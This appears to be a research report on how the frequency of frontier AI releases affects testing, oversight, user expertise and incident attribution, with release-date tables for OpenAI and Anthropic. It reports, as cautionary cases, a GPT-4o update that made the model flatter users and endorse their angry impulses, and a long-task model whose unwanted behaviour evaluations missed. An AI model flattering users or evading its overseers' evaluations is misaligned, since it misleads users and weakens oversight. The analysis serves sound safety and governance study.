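# Release cadence as a safety variable in frontier AI deployment

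## What release cadence is and what it could affect

Release cadence is how often a developer changes the AI system that people use, whether or not it announces the change. The release interval is the time between a developer's consecutive releases. This interval is now short at the leading companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dates GPT-6 Sol and Luna to September 22, 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol to a week later, and GPT-6.1 Terra to October 26. These dates cover only changes that came with a new name. Some people who work on AI safety worry that nobody can test, learn or supervise a system that changes this fast. Others think frequent small changes are safer for any software because faults are easier to find and undo.

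Release cadence concerns deployment, which is separate from how fast a company develops new models. A developer can train much stronger models and keep them in-house for months, or ship small revisions of an old model every week. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, is about the pace of the company's model development and describes how new security and monitoring measures guide it.

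### The layers of a deployed system

ChatGPT combines several parts, all built on a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Pre-training on a vast body of text produces a base model, and post-training then shapes how that model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training process. OpenAI first trains the base model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write responses to prompts, scores them using reward signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A developer can repeat post-training on an existing model as often as it likes. OpenAI did so for five major updates to GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, in the year after its launch.

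Several components besides the weights can substantially change a model's answers. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. Filters, usually smaller models called classifiers, flag or block certain requests and answers. A router sends each request to a particular model. Tools let the model search the web or run code, and another setting limits how long a "reasoning" model may work before it replies. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) reported that the router sent cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A user who chose Opus 5.5 could therefore get an answer from a different model.

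*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes by where in the stack they happen. Model-layer changes alter the weights, for example through more post-training or through quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save computing. System-layer changes alter the prompt, filters, routing, tools or computing budget, but not the weights. The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model.

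Nearly all of this can change while the model's name stays the same, and how much depends on what the name refers to. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that can point to different snapshots over time. Their names can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes an alias, `chat-latest`, that follows whatever ChatGPT currently runs. OpenAI moved it to a newer snapshot on June 24, 2026 and again on August 6. It recommends other models for customers' finished products.

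Even a snapshot doesn't fix everything that affects a model's output. Anthropic promises to keep the weights constant for the life of a model ID, but it can change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the code that picks each next word from the model's probabilities), occasionally with small visible effects. It also revises the system prompt in its apps from time to time. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains one version of the core prompt for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. The versions used in other chats are unpublished.

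### New models, updated models and system-layer changes

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include examples of each kind of release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which began reaching paying ChatGPT users on July 9, 2026, was a new model with a new name. On May 28, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name, to make its answers easier to read, with fewer bullet points. On January 22, it made a system-layer change to GPT-5.2 Instant, rewriting part of the system prompt to make the model's default personality more conversational.

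A single release can combine more than one kind of change. The May update also removed canvas, an editing tool, from GPT-5.5 Instant on the same day that it changed the model's writing habits. Four weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol came out, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a version tuned for everyday conversation. Only the Chat part of the product got that version. Work and Codex, the company's tools for longer tasks and programming, kept the existing one, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" now referred to two different versions. Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026) reported a similar release in November, when OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for the Chat tab.

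The kind of release matters for safety partly because it determines which tests a change has to pass. In the process OpenAI described in 2025, every candidate went through general evaluations and safety checks. OpenAI reserved red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find faults before others do, for models at the frontier of capability and for risky new products. It published a system card, a report on how a model was tested and what the tests found, only for big launches. Counting a new frontier model and a reworded prompt as one release each therefore gives little indication of how much testing was done.

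Any of these releases can also be a silent update, which is a change that affects behaviour but that the developer has not publicly tied to a named version and date. Abraham and Bucknall use the term this way whether or not the developer intended to conceal the change. A developer may think a change is too small to mention. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

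### What travels with frequency

A developer that releases more often usually changes other things too, and any of them could be what makes its product safer or more dangerous.

Release cadence could affect batch size, the number of separate changes shipped together. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several candidate improvements, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they led the model to flatter users. Infrequent releases tend to be large because work accumulates between them, though a developer could also release rarely and change little. At the other extreme, *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor trains a programming assistant on live use and can produce a new version every five hours. Each version presumably changes little, but there is also little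 time to examine it.

The testing window is the time between a tester's first access and the deadline for reporting findings. It does not have to shrink when the interval between releases does. A company with enough staff could test three candidates at a time, each for six weeks, and still release one every two weeks. We would need companies' records to know whether they do this.

The notice users get also varies independently. In a single announcement in May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice of o3's retirement and 30 days' notice of GPT-4.5's. When it withdrew the GPT-5.1 models that March, existing conversations continued on their successors. OpenAI says it gives API customers notice so they can try the replacement and test their own applications before the old model shuts down.

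A staged rollout limits how many people a change reaches at once. The developer releases to a small share of users first and to more if nothing goes wrong. The term covers quite different arrangements. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went first to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, so that its capabilities could be assessed before the public launch. GPT-6 Astra started with enterprise customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved cyber defenders, and Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* said that ordinary subscribers would follow "in the coming days". A few days between groups is long enough to notice a crash, but probably too short to notice that a model gives slightly worse medical advice. Approved security specialists are also not the users most likely to ask for such advice.

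Rolling back to the previous version limits the damage once someone has noticed a problem. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Changing a system prompt is faster than restoring weights. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery quickly, then began restoring the old weights on Monday, which took around 24 hours. Rollback also depends on the old version still existing and still being compatible with everything built around it since.

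Frequent releases can increase or decrease the number of versions in service at once, depending on how quickly the developer retires old ones. A 2026 Anthropic comparison page lists four Claude models, each meant for different work. Other companies can also keep a version available after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. Each version in service adds to the monitoring work and gives users another model to fall back on.

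### Four outcomes and how to measure them

"Safer" is too vague to test, so it helps to split it into outcomes that cadence could plausibly affect.

Oversight quality is how well the people responsible for a system, inside and outside the company, know what is running and can act on that knowledge. One measure is the share of changes that lead to a new risk assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of published safety policies, rates developers partly on how often they commit to evaluating. One developer scored 10% on this item. It promised an assessment at a model's first external deployment, and for later versions only if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. The reviewers objected that safeguards may already be inadequate by the time anyone notices a jump in capability. Another measure is whether published evaluations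 name the exact snapshot tested, which is one of the 29 questions Abraham and Bucknall use to score developers. Both measures cover commitments and documentation. A direct measure would count the times that oversight delayed, altered or stopped a release, but outsiders rarely see those cases.

Testing depth is how much of a system's possible misbehaviour someone examines before the public meets it. The easiest measures to record are the length of the testing window, the hours of red-teaming, and the number and range of evaluations. Whether the tests ran on the version that shipped also matters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says its tests did, though Abraham and Bucknall point out that some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal snapshots. Time is only a proxy for depth. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy,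 the tendency to flatter and agree, so another month of the same automated tests would probably have produced the same good results. More time with its expert testers might have helped, since some of them had said the model felt slightly off.

User expertise is how well people know what a system gets right, what it gets wrong and when to check its work. Researchers can measure it by giving people tasks with an AI assistant and recording how often they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones, before and after an update. Negative flips, which are tasks the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, matter most because users had good reason to trust the system on them before the update. People now have little time to build this expertise. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel that put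 the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. Customers choose some of this turnover, but not all of it. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users complained that its replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). These complaints are evidence of attachment and annoyance, but they do not establish whether people made more mistakes with the new model.

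Incident attribution is the ability to trace a harmful event to the change that caused it. It can be measured by the share of incidents in which an investigator can name the snapshot, prompt and filters that were running at the time, and by how long that takes. Detection lag is the related measure of the time between a fault's release and its recognition. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 on two settings and, by accident, on a third, called Extended, which people choose for their hardest questions. The model's name stayed the same, so it gave users who got poor answers in late January no sign of the change. OpenAI corrected the Extended setting on February 4, 25 days after the error, having made one more deliberate reduction elsewhere in the meantime.

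### The causal question

To measure how release cadence affects safety, we have to compare the same changes released at different paces, since a dangerous new capability is dangerous at any pace. We can isolate the effect of frequency by varying only the interval between releases and keeping batch size, testing windows and staging fixed. We can also let those adjust as they would in practice. A government considering a minimum interval between releases needs this second comparison, because developers would respond to the rule by shipping bigger batches, testing for longer, or both.

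Simply comparing fast releases with slow ones answers neither question, because developers choose their pace partly in response to risk. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model, and that it slowed development and expanded testing. If developers regularly hold back their most dangerous models, slow releases will have the worse record even where the delay reduced harm. The comparison can also be biased against fast releases. When a developer responds to a bad release with a prompt patch and a rollback, each counts as another change to the system people use, so the problems will seem to come from releasing too often.

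An experiment would remove these distortions, but none has varied a frontier developer's cadence. Companies' routine A/B tests compare versions of a model rather than update schedules. To test cadence, a company would have to keep large groups of users on different schedules for months, withhold improvements and security fixes from some of them in a competitive market, and then wait for serious incidents, which are rare. The available evidence, all of it incomplete, comes from theory, developers' own records, older industries that changed their pace or had regulators set it, laboratory studies of users, and failures that became public.

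## How the interval between releases could raise or lower risk

The simple arithmetic model below shows whether more frequent releases should raise or lower risk, and under what conditions. It covers five mechanisms: the work of setting up an evaluation, the load on testers who serve several developers, batch size, the attribution of faults, and what users learn and lose. Calculations that use release intervals mostly compare 170 days with 49. All the numbers are illustrative, so the direction of each effect matters more than its size.

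### Set-up cost

Before testers can measure a new model, they have to connect it to their software, adapt their tasks to its tools and check that their scoring still works. If this takes 5 days, a 28-day testing window leaves 23 days for measurement, and a 7-day window leaves 2. Shortening the window by 75% therefore cuts measurement time by more than 90%.

Testers also spend more of the year on set-up when releases are frequent. A tester who follows one developer spends about 11 days a year on set-up if the developer releases a model every 170 days, and about 37 days if it releases one every 49 days.

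Reusing old work can shorten set-up. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), an update reopens only the parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Testers can often keep their task definitions, reference answers and scoring rules, but they need new evidence about the model's outputs if the model has changed materially. If reuse cut set-up to one day, the 7-day window would leave 6 days for testing instead of 2, which is still too short for a three-week experiment. Testers also need to know what the developer changed so they can tell which parts to reopen.

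Set-up costs also affect how many changes developers put into each release. *Working in small batches*, a guide from the software delivery research programme DORA, gives the fixed cost of handing off changes as one reason teams ship large batches. An AI developer that had to pay for a full evaluation at every release would have the same reason to save up changes. Cheaper evaluation could therefore lead to smaller releases, and a rule that made every release expensive could lead to larger ones.

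### Load on shared testers

Outside testers often work with several developers. If six developers each release a model every 170 days, a new model arrives every 28 days on average. If each releases every 49 days, one arrives every 8 days. If one team takes 28 days to evaluate a model, keeping up requires about one team on the slower schedule and 3.4 on the faster one.

One team is enough for the slower schedule only if models arrive at even intervals and every evaluation takes exactly 28 days. If two developers release in the same week, one of them has to wait. A quiet month beforehand doesn't help, because the team can't test a model it hasn't received. The team can clear a backlog only with its spare capacity, so 28 days of accumulated work takes 56 days to clear at 50% load and 280 days at 90%. More releases will probably bunch together in the meantime.

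A standard approximation from queueing theory puts the average wait at

wait = [load ÷ (1 − load)] × irregularity × evaluation time.

The irregularity term is 0 if arrivals and evaluation times never vary, and 1 if both are highly random. If it is 1, a developer would wait an average of 28 days for a team at 50% load, 112 days at 80%, and 252 days at 90%. A more regular schedule, with a term of 0.25, would cut the 252-day wait to 63 days, but the wait would still grow steeply as the load approached 100%. Above 100%, the queue would keep growing. A single team with enough work for 3.4 teams would fall another 2.4 days behind every day.

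Developers don't usually delay a launch because models are queuing for evaluation, so frequent releases are more likely to shorten the evaluations. A single team that accepted a model every 8 days would have about 3 days left for each one after set-up, compared with 23 on the slower schedule. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks. A developer could solve its part of the problem by paying for more teams, except that researchers often share one rate-limited connection to the model, and hiring more of them doesn't make that connection faster.

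### Batch size

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Twelve changes in one release have 66 possible pairwise interactions (12 × 11 ÷ 2). If the developer ships them in four releases of three, each release has only 3 pairs among its own changes, or 12 in total.

The other 54 pairs still arise across releases, because each new change can interact with everything that shipped before it. The first release adds 3 pairs, the second 12, the third 21 and the fourth 30, so users end up with a product that has the same 66 possible interactions as if everything had shipped at once.

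If the changes are split across four releases, testers never face more than 30 new pairs at a time, and the earlier pairs have already had some use. Testers get this advantage only if they test the whole system at every release. If they looked only at the latest three changes each time, they would cover 12 of the 66 pairs. Four full evaluations also take 20 days of set-up instead of 5, so small batches leave less time for thorough testing unless set-up is quick.

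OpenAI believes the changes it combined in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. DORA warns against working in small batches and then regrouping them before testing or release. Smaller releases might have made the responsible change easier to find, but OpenAI would still have needed a test for flattery. Shipping the changes one by one might also have made the flattery grow too gradually for anyone to notice.

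### Attribution

When someone discovers a fault, any change made while it went unnoticed could be the cause. The expected number of possible causes is the rate of changes multiplied by the time taken to notice the fault. At one change a week, a fault noticed after two weeks has about 2 possible causes, and one noticed after six months has about 26. At one change a day, a fault noticed after six months would have about 180.

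Batching changes doesn't alter their average rate, but it sets a minimum number of possible causes to investigate when a fault appears. If a developer saves up 12 weekly changes and ships them together, an investigator has 12 possible causes to consider even when the fault appears within an hour, whereas weekly releases would usually leave one. If the fault takes 12 weeks to notice, weekly releases also leave about 12 and lose most of their advantage. Good records could restore some of it, because an investigator who can date the first bad answer can rule out every later change.

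Frequent releases should help most with faults that show up quickly, such as crashes or a sudden rise in refused requests, and least with harm that builds up over months of conversation. Late discovery also makes a rollback harder. To undo a change from 12 weeks earlier, the developer has to give up everything it has shipped since, including security fixes, or find a way to remove that change and keep the rest.

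### What users learn and lose

Suppose a user's expertise runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing about where a model fails, to 1, for someone who knows all there is to know. Each day the user closes about a thirtieth of the remaining gap. Someone who has expertise *s* just after a release will, *t* days later, have

1 − (1 − s) × e^(−t/30).

This is what a 30-day learning constant means: a complete beginner reaches 63% after 30 days. Now suppose each release destroys half of what the user has learned. After enough releases the pattern repeats, and the user starts every interval at *s* and ends it at 2*s*. If the interval is *T* days and *x* stands for e^(−T/30), then 2s = 1 − (1 − s)x, which gives

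s = (1 − x) ÷ (2 − x).

With releases every 49 days, *x* is about 0.195, and the user climbs from 45% to 89% before falling back again. With releases every 170 days, the user climbs from 50% to almost 100%. Averaging the learning curve over the whole interval gives

average expertise = 1 − (30/T) × (1 − s) × (1 − x),

or about 73% at 49-day intervals and 91% at 170.

Much of that difference comes from assuming that every release, however small, destroys half of what people know. A developer could instead ship seven weekly updates that each destroy about 9%, which add up to the same loss over 49 days. Average expertise would be about 70%, only slightly below the 73% for a single large release. In this model, average expertise depends much less on the number of releases than on how quickly the developer makes users' knowledge obsolete. Users would lose almost none of their expertise from frequent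 updates that don't change the AI's behaviour.

Knowing a model well also doesn't guarantee using it safely. A user who knows 73% of what there is to know about a reliable model may make fewer mistakes than one who knows 91% about an unreliable model. Silent updates are worse than announced ones because users don't know they have anything to relearn. Only experiments on users can establish how much knowledge they lose after an update and how fast they recover it.

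### The case for small, reversible changes

Software engineers have argued for years that releasing more often can make releases safer. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a company that released every six months. Installation took three or four stressful weeks and never worked on the first try. Someone proposed releasing every 9 or 12 months instead, but the operations team asked for monthly releases. The team expected this to force the company to automate the process, and to make breakages easier to fix because each release would contain fewer changes.

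The same article distinguishes risky behaviour, such as drunk driving, from risky processes, such as switching a website to its backup data centre. Practice makes only the processes safer. One such switch at Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, took 10 hours. The company then held drills every two months and eventually cut the time to an hour. Release procedures can benefit from practice too. According to GDS's *Regular releases reduce risk* (2012), the developers of GOV.UK, the British government's website, had run their release process more than a thousand times before the first test version reached the public. They also found small releases easier to understand beforehand and to undo.

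Continuous Delivery's *Four Principles of Low-Risk Software Releases* (2012) recommends incremental releases, small batches and a focus on resilience, meaning quick recovery from failures. It also recommends separating deployment from release, so that a team can install new code in the live system before users can see it. AI developers can do something similar with shadow evaluation, which gives testers realistic evidence by running the new version on real requests alongside the old one, without anyone seeing or acting on its answers.

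Humble writes in *Continuous Delivery Sounds Great, but Will It Work Here?* that continuous delivery requires comprehensive automated tests and loosely coupled components that teams can test and deploy separately. Amazon took four years to rebuild its core platform this way. Supporters of continuous deployment also accept some limits. InfoQ, a software publication, notes that frequent deployment often leaves less room to test multiple configurations, and that products with high safety requirements might not be able to adopt continuous deployment fully.

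AI systems meet these conditions only in part. A prompt, filter or router is a separate component, and a developer can quickly restore its old version. The weights aren't modular, because post-training meant to improve one skill can change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Automated tests catch only the kinds of failure that someone thought to test for.

But a developer can release different parts of its product at different cadences. Humble describes how the online marketplace Etsy kept its payment-card systems separate from the rest of its site. A dedicated team looked after them, and each change had to be approved by someone other than the person who wrote it. An AI company could likewise update its app every day but change the model weights and safety filters only after a longer review.

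### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI has a separate argument for iterative deployment, its practice of releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next one. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans, would be safer than a sudden one. People and governments would have time to understand the technology and regulate it while the stakes were still fairly low. The company said that planning in isolation was very difficult because most expert predictions had been wrong, and that deploying weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which developers had only one chance to get something right.

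OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if a dangerous system will appear suddenly, developers should practise by treating today's models with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. If progress is continuous, each model resembles the next, so experience with one is the best preparation for its successor. OpenAI now takes the second view, under which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

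OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring access. This is good evidence that real use reveals problems that testing misses, but weaker evidence for frequent public releases, because the deployment was small and closely watched, and OpenAI was willing to stop it.

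Iterative deployment can also be slow. OpenAI released GPT-2, its 2019 language model, in stages over several months. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, says that OpenAI shared lessons at each step and that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that society has to understand and integrate each new level of capability, and that this "requires time".

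If capabilities grow at a fixed rate, releasing more often means smaller steps, which supports OpenAI's case. But if growth also speeds up, the steps may be no smaller, and people have less time between them. Developers also need to learn from each release before the next one. With releases every 49 days, a fault that takes 60 days to recognise will be found only after the next model has shipped.

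### Replies to both arguments

The most serious objection is that a developer can't reverse some harms. A rollback restores the old model, but it doesn't recover stolen data or erase instructions that someone has already copied. A staged rollout also helps less when a single user could do enormous damage. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them.

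Some harms also appear too slowly for trial and error to catch. The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did damage that a test would have needed decades of large-scale use to reveal. The essay also warns that developers may train away the visible signs of a problem and leave its cause in place. It compares this to paying programmers for fewer error messages, which encourages them to let the software fail silently.

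Learning from users can also create problems. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that selecting training material through earlier models' use acts as a hidden reward. This reward may conflict with the model's safety training, and reviewers have no written version to inspect. More frequent rounds of this training give developers more chances to correct the effect, but also give it more chances to build up before they notice.

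Small changes can also accumulate without review. Suppose a 10% rise in a model's rate of harmful answers triggers a full assessment. If reviewers compared each version only with the previous one, twelve updates that each raised the rate by 3% would raise it by 43% in total without triggering an assessment. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one would trigger an assessment at the fourth update. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies a related weakness in rules for AI that companies use internally, which is that assessments happen at particular moments while the systems change continuously. The EU's code of practice requires reassessment after a material change in capabilities, but lets providers decide what counts as material. Abraham and Bucknall find that rules rarely tie such terms to clear thresholds in a model's behaviour.

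A short interval between releases doesn't guarantee a small step in capability. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could compromise a simulated network with no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure their underlying ability rather than what ordinary users could get them to do.

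Jumps like this are possible even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. If an attack requires 50 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 61%, and at 99.9% in 95%. Steady progress on single steps could therefore take models from almost never completing an attack to usually completing it. Experience with the earlier model would give little warning about how people might use the later one.

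Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's systems would always fit that pattern. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He also thinks companies can be bolder with models they keep on their own servers, because they can still switch them off. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that it would change its plans if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, and that it might then restrict some systems to trusted users or controlled settings.

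### What each mechanism predicts

Each mechanism implies something that records or experiments could contradict.

| Mechanism | What we should see if it matters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | Shorter windows cut useful testing more than proportionally, and long tests disappear first | Testers cover as much as before by reusing earlier work |
| Shared testers | Evaluations get shorter or later when several developers release close together | Testing depth doesn't change in busy months |
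| Batch size | Splitting the same changes into smaller releases makes faults easier to find, and prevents more of them if testers check the whole system each time | Small releases cause as much harm and take as long to diagnose |
| Attribution | Frequent releases speed up the diagnosis of quick faults but not of slow ones | Investigators trace slow faults just as easily when changes are frequent |
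| User learning | Users make more mistakes just after an update, especially where behaviour has changed most, and then recover | Users do equally well before and after |
| Learning from deployment | Later versions repeat fewer of the faults found in earlier ones, provided the lessons arrive in time | The same kinds of fault keep coming back |

The most informative studies would group faults by how long they take to notice. If faster releases reduce harm from faults noticed within hours but increase harm from faults that take months to notice, an average across all faults could show no effect of cadence.

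## How often AI developers release models

OpenAI and Anthropic both released general-purpose models more often in 2026 than in 2025, but the size of the change depends on what counts as a release. The table below dates each new general-purpose text model. It excludes special-purpose models (such as those for coding, voice and images), open-weight models (which anyone can download), and versions that differ only in using more computing time per answer. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's changelog, and from Anthropic's *Release notes* (for its apps) and *Claude Platform release notes* (for developers). The first OpenAI date comes from endoflife.date, which tracks product lifecycles. The November 2026 dates come from Releasebot's copies of the companies' notes, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* and *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes*.

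| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May–Dec 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13), GPT-4o mini (July 18), o1-preview and o1-mini (Sept 12), o1 (Dec 17) | Sonnet 3.5 (June 20), upgraded Sonnet 3.5 (Oct 22), Haiku 3.5 (Nov 4) |
| Jan–June 2025 | o3-mini (Jan 31), GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), GPT-4.1 (Apr 14), o3 and o4-mini (Apr 16) | Sonnet 3.7 (Feb 24), Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 22) |
| July–Dec 2025 | GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 29), Haiku 4.5 (Oct 15), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) |
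| Jan–June 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant (Mar 3), GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (Mar 17), GPT-5.5 (Apr 24) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Sonnet 4.6 (Feb 17), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (June 9), Sonnet 5 (June 30) |
| July–Nov 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (July 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sept 3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Sept 22), GPT-6.1 Sol (Sept 29), GPT-6.1 Terra (Oct 26), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (Nov 17) | Opus 5 (July 24), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Sept 1), Opus 5.5 (Sept 22), Sonnet 5.5 (Sept 28), Haiku 5.5 (Oct 7), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Nov 9) |

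OpenAI's average interval between releases fell from 51 days in 2025 to 34 in 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 64 to 29, counting each interval in the year it ended. Individual intervals varied a lot. In 2026, Anthropic once went 73 days between releases and once only 6.

The 170-day and 49-day intervals in the arithmetic model match OpenAI's median gaps between releases in 2023 and early 2026, but both medians are based on very few releases. The 2023 median is the midpoint of two gaps: 104 days from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to GPT-4, and 237 days from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. The 2026 median is based on three gaps (56, 28 and 49 days) between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and includes GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Without that model, there are two gaps, with a median of about 67 days.

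### Flagships, variants and everything else

Much of the increase in 2026 came from smaller and cheaper models. If we count only releases that became the company's most capable general-purpose model, OpenAI made five in both 2025 and 2026, and its average interval fell only slightly, from 72 days to 68. Anthropic's average interval fell more, from 80 days to 58, but that is still much less than a halving.

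Counting OpenAI's API models of every type, including those for speech, images and video, gives a different pattern. endoflife.date has 7 entries for 2023, 8 for 2024, 41 for 2025 and 38 for 2026 up to November 26. By this count, OpenAI's releases accelerated sharply between 2024 and 2025 and then levelled off. But the list has three entries for one family that OpenAI launched in three sizes on the same day, so the count reflects the breadth of the product range as well as the pace of releases.

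The best way to count releases depends on the purpose. Someone worried about new dangerous capabilities should mostly watch the top models. A team that has to evaluate every new model should also count the small ones, since each needs its own set-up and tests. A business that relies on one product can ignore most of the table. Anthropic, for instance, has released a new version of Sonnet roughly every four months since mid-2024. The average interval between Sonnet versions was 114 days in 2025 and 121 days in 2026, while Anthropic's releases overall became more than twice as frequent.

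The average interval between Sonnet releases rose slightly if the count includes Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade to Sonnet 3.5, which kept the same name. If the count includes only new names, the average fell from 155 days to 121. Three intervals a year are too few for either trend to mean much.

### The same months, two opposite trends

OpenAI's releases sped up overall between April and October 2026. According to its changelog, the intervals between new general-purpose models, starting with GPT-5.5, were 76, 56, 19, 7 and 27 days, although the last was longer than the two before it.

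OpenAI introduced `chat-latest`, an alias that tracks the model in ChatGPT, on May 5 and moved it to a new snapshot on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7. Releases slowed over this period, with intervals of 23, 27, 43 and 62 days.

Both counts are correct, but they describe the experience of different users. Before September, a programmer who tried each new model in the API had at least eight weeks with it, and after that less than four. Chat tab users went longer between changes, though the changes weren't necessarily smaller. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that the October 7 update brought the Chat tab both GPT-6 and answers that could include interactive tools such as calculators and games.

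The alias doesn't cover everyone who uses the Chat tab either, since by October it followed the model for paying customers. On October 29 OpenAI updated GPT-6 for people on the Free and Go plans to make it more concise and less flattering, but did not change the main model on the Plus and Pro plans. A count based on either the alias or new model names would miss that update.

Some fixes released under an existing model name are large enough to matter to testers. Three days after launching GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI corrected a fault that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers whose applications used images to rerun their evaluations. The fix doesn't appear in any list of model launches.

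The date of a release can be ambiguous too. GPT-5.3-Codex reached users of OpenAI's own coding tools on February 5, 2026 and the API on February 24. GPT-6 Sol reached the Chat tab 15 days after the API. At the US government's request, OpenAI gave a few partners access to GPT-5.6 before its public launch. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 and restored it on July 1, which could also count as a release date.

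### Counts across the industry

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, pooled 67 flagship releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The average gap between one release and the next, by any of the seven companies, was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure is consistent with the 23 releases between January 1 and July 16, which average one every 8 or 9 days.

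The 8-day gap is the time between releases from any company in the industry, so individual companies release less often. Meta released nothing in that period, and the other six companies averaged about 51 days each between releases. Segreto calls the industry figure largely a composition effect, because more companies were releasing models. That explains why the figure is so low better than it explains why it fell, since OpenAI and Anthropic also sped up. Between 2024 and 2026, the industry gap shrank by a factor of 3.6, while Segreto's averages for single companies shrank by a factor of 2.9 at OpenAI (103 days to 35) and 4 at Anthropic (116 to 29).

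The table above gives the same averages as Segreto's for both companies in 2025 and for Anthropic in early 2026 if we drop the gap that spans each New Year. Dropping that gap makes releases look more frequent, because both companies went longer than usual without a release over the winter. It lowers OpenAI's average for 2026 up to November from 34 days to 29, and Anthropic's from 29 to 25.

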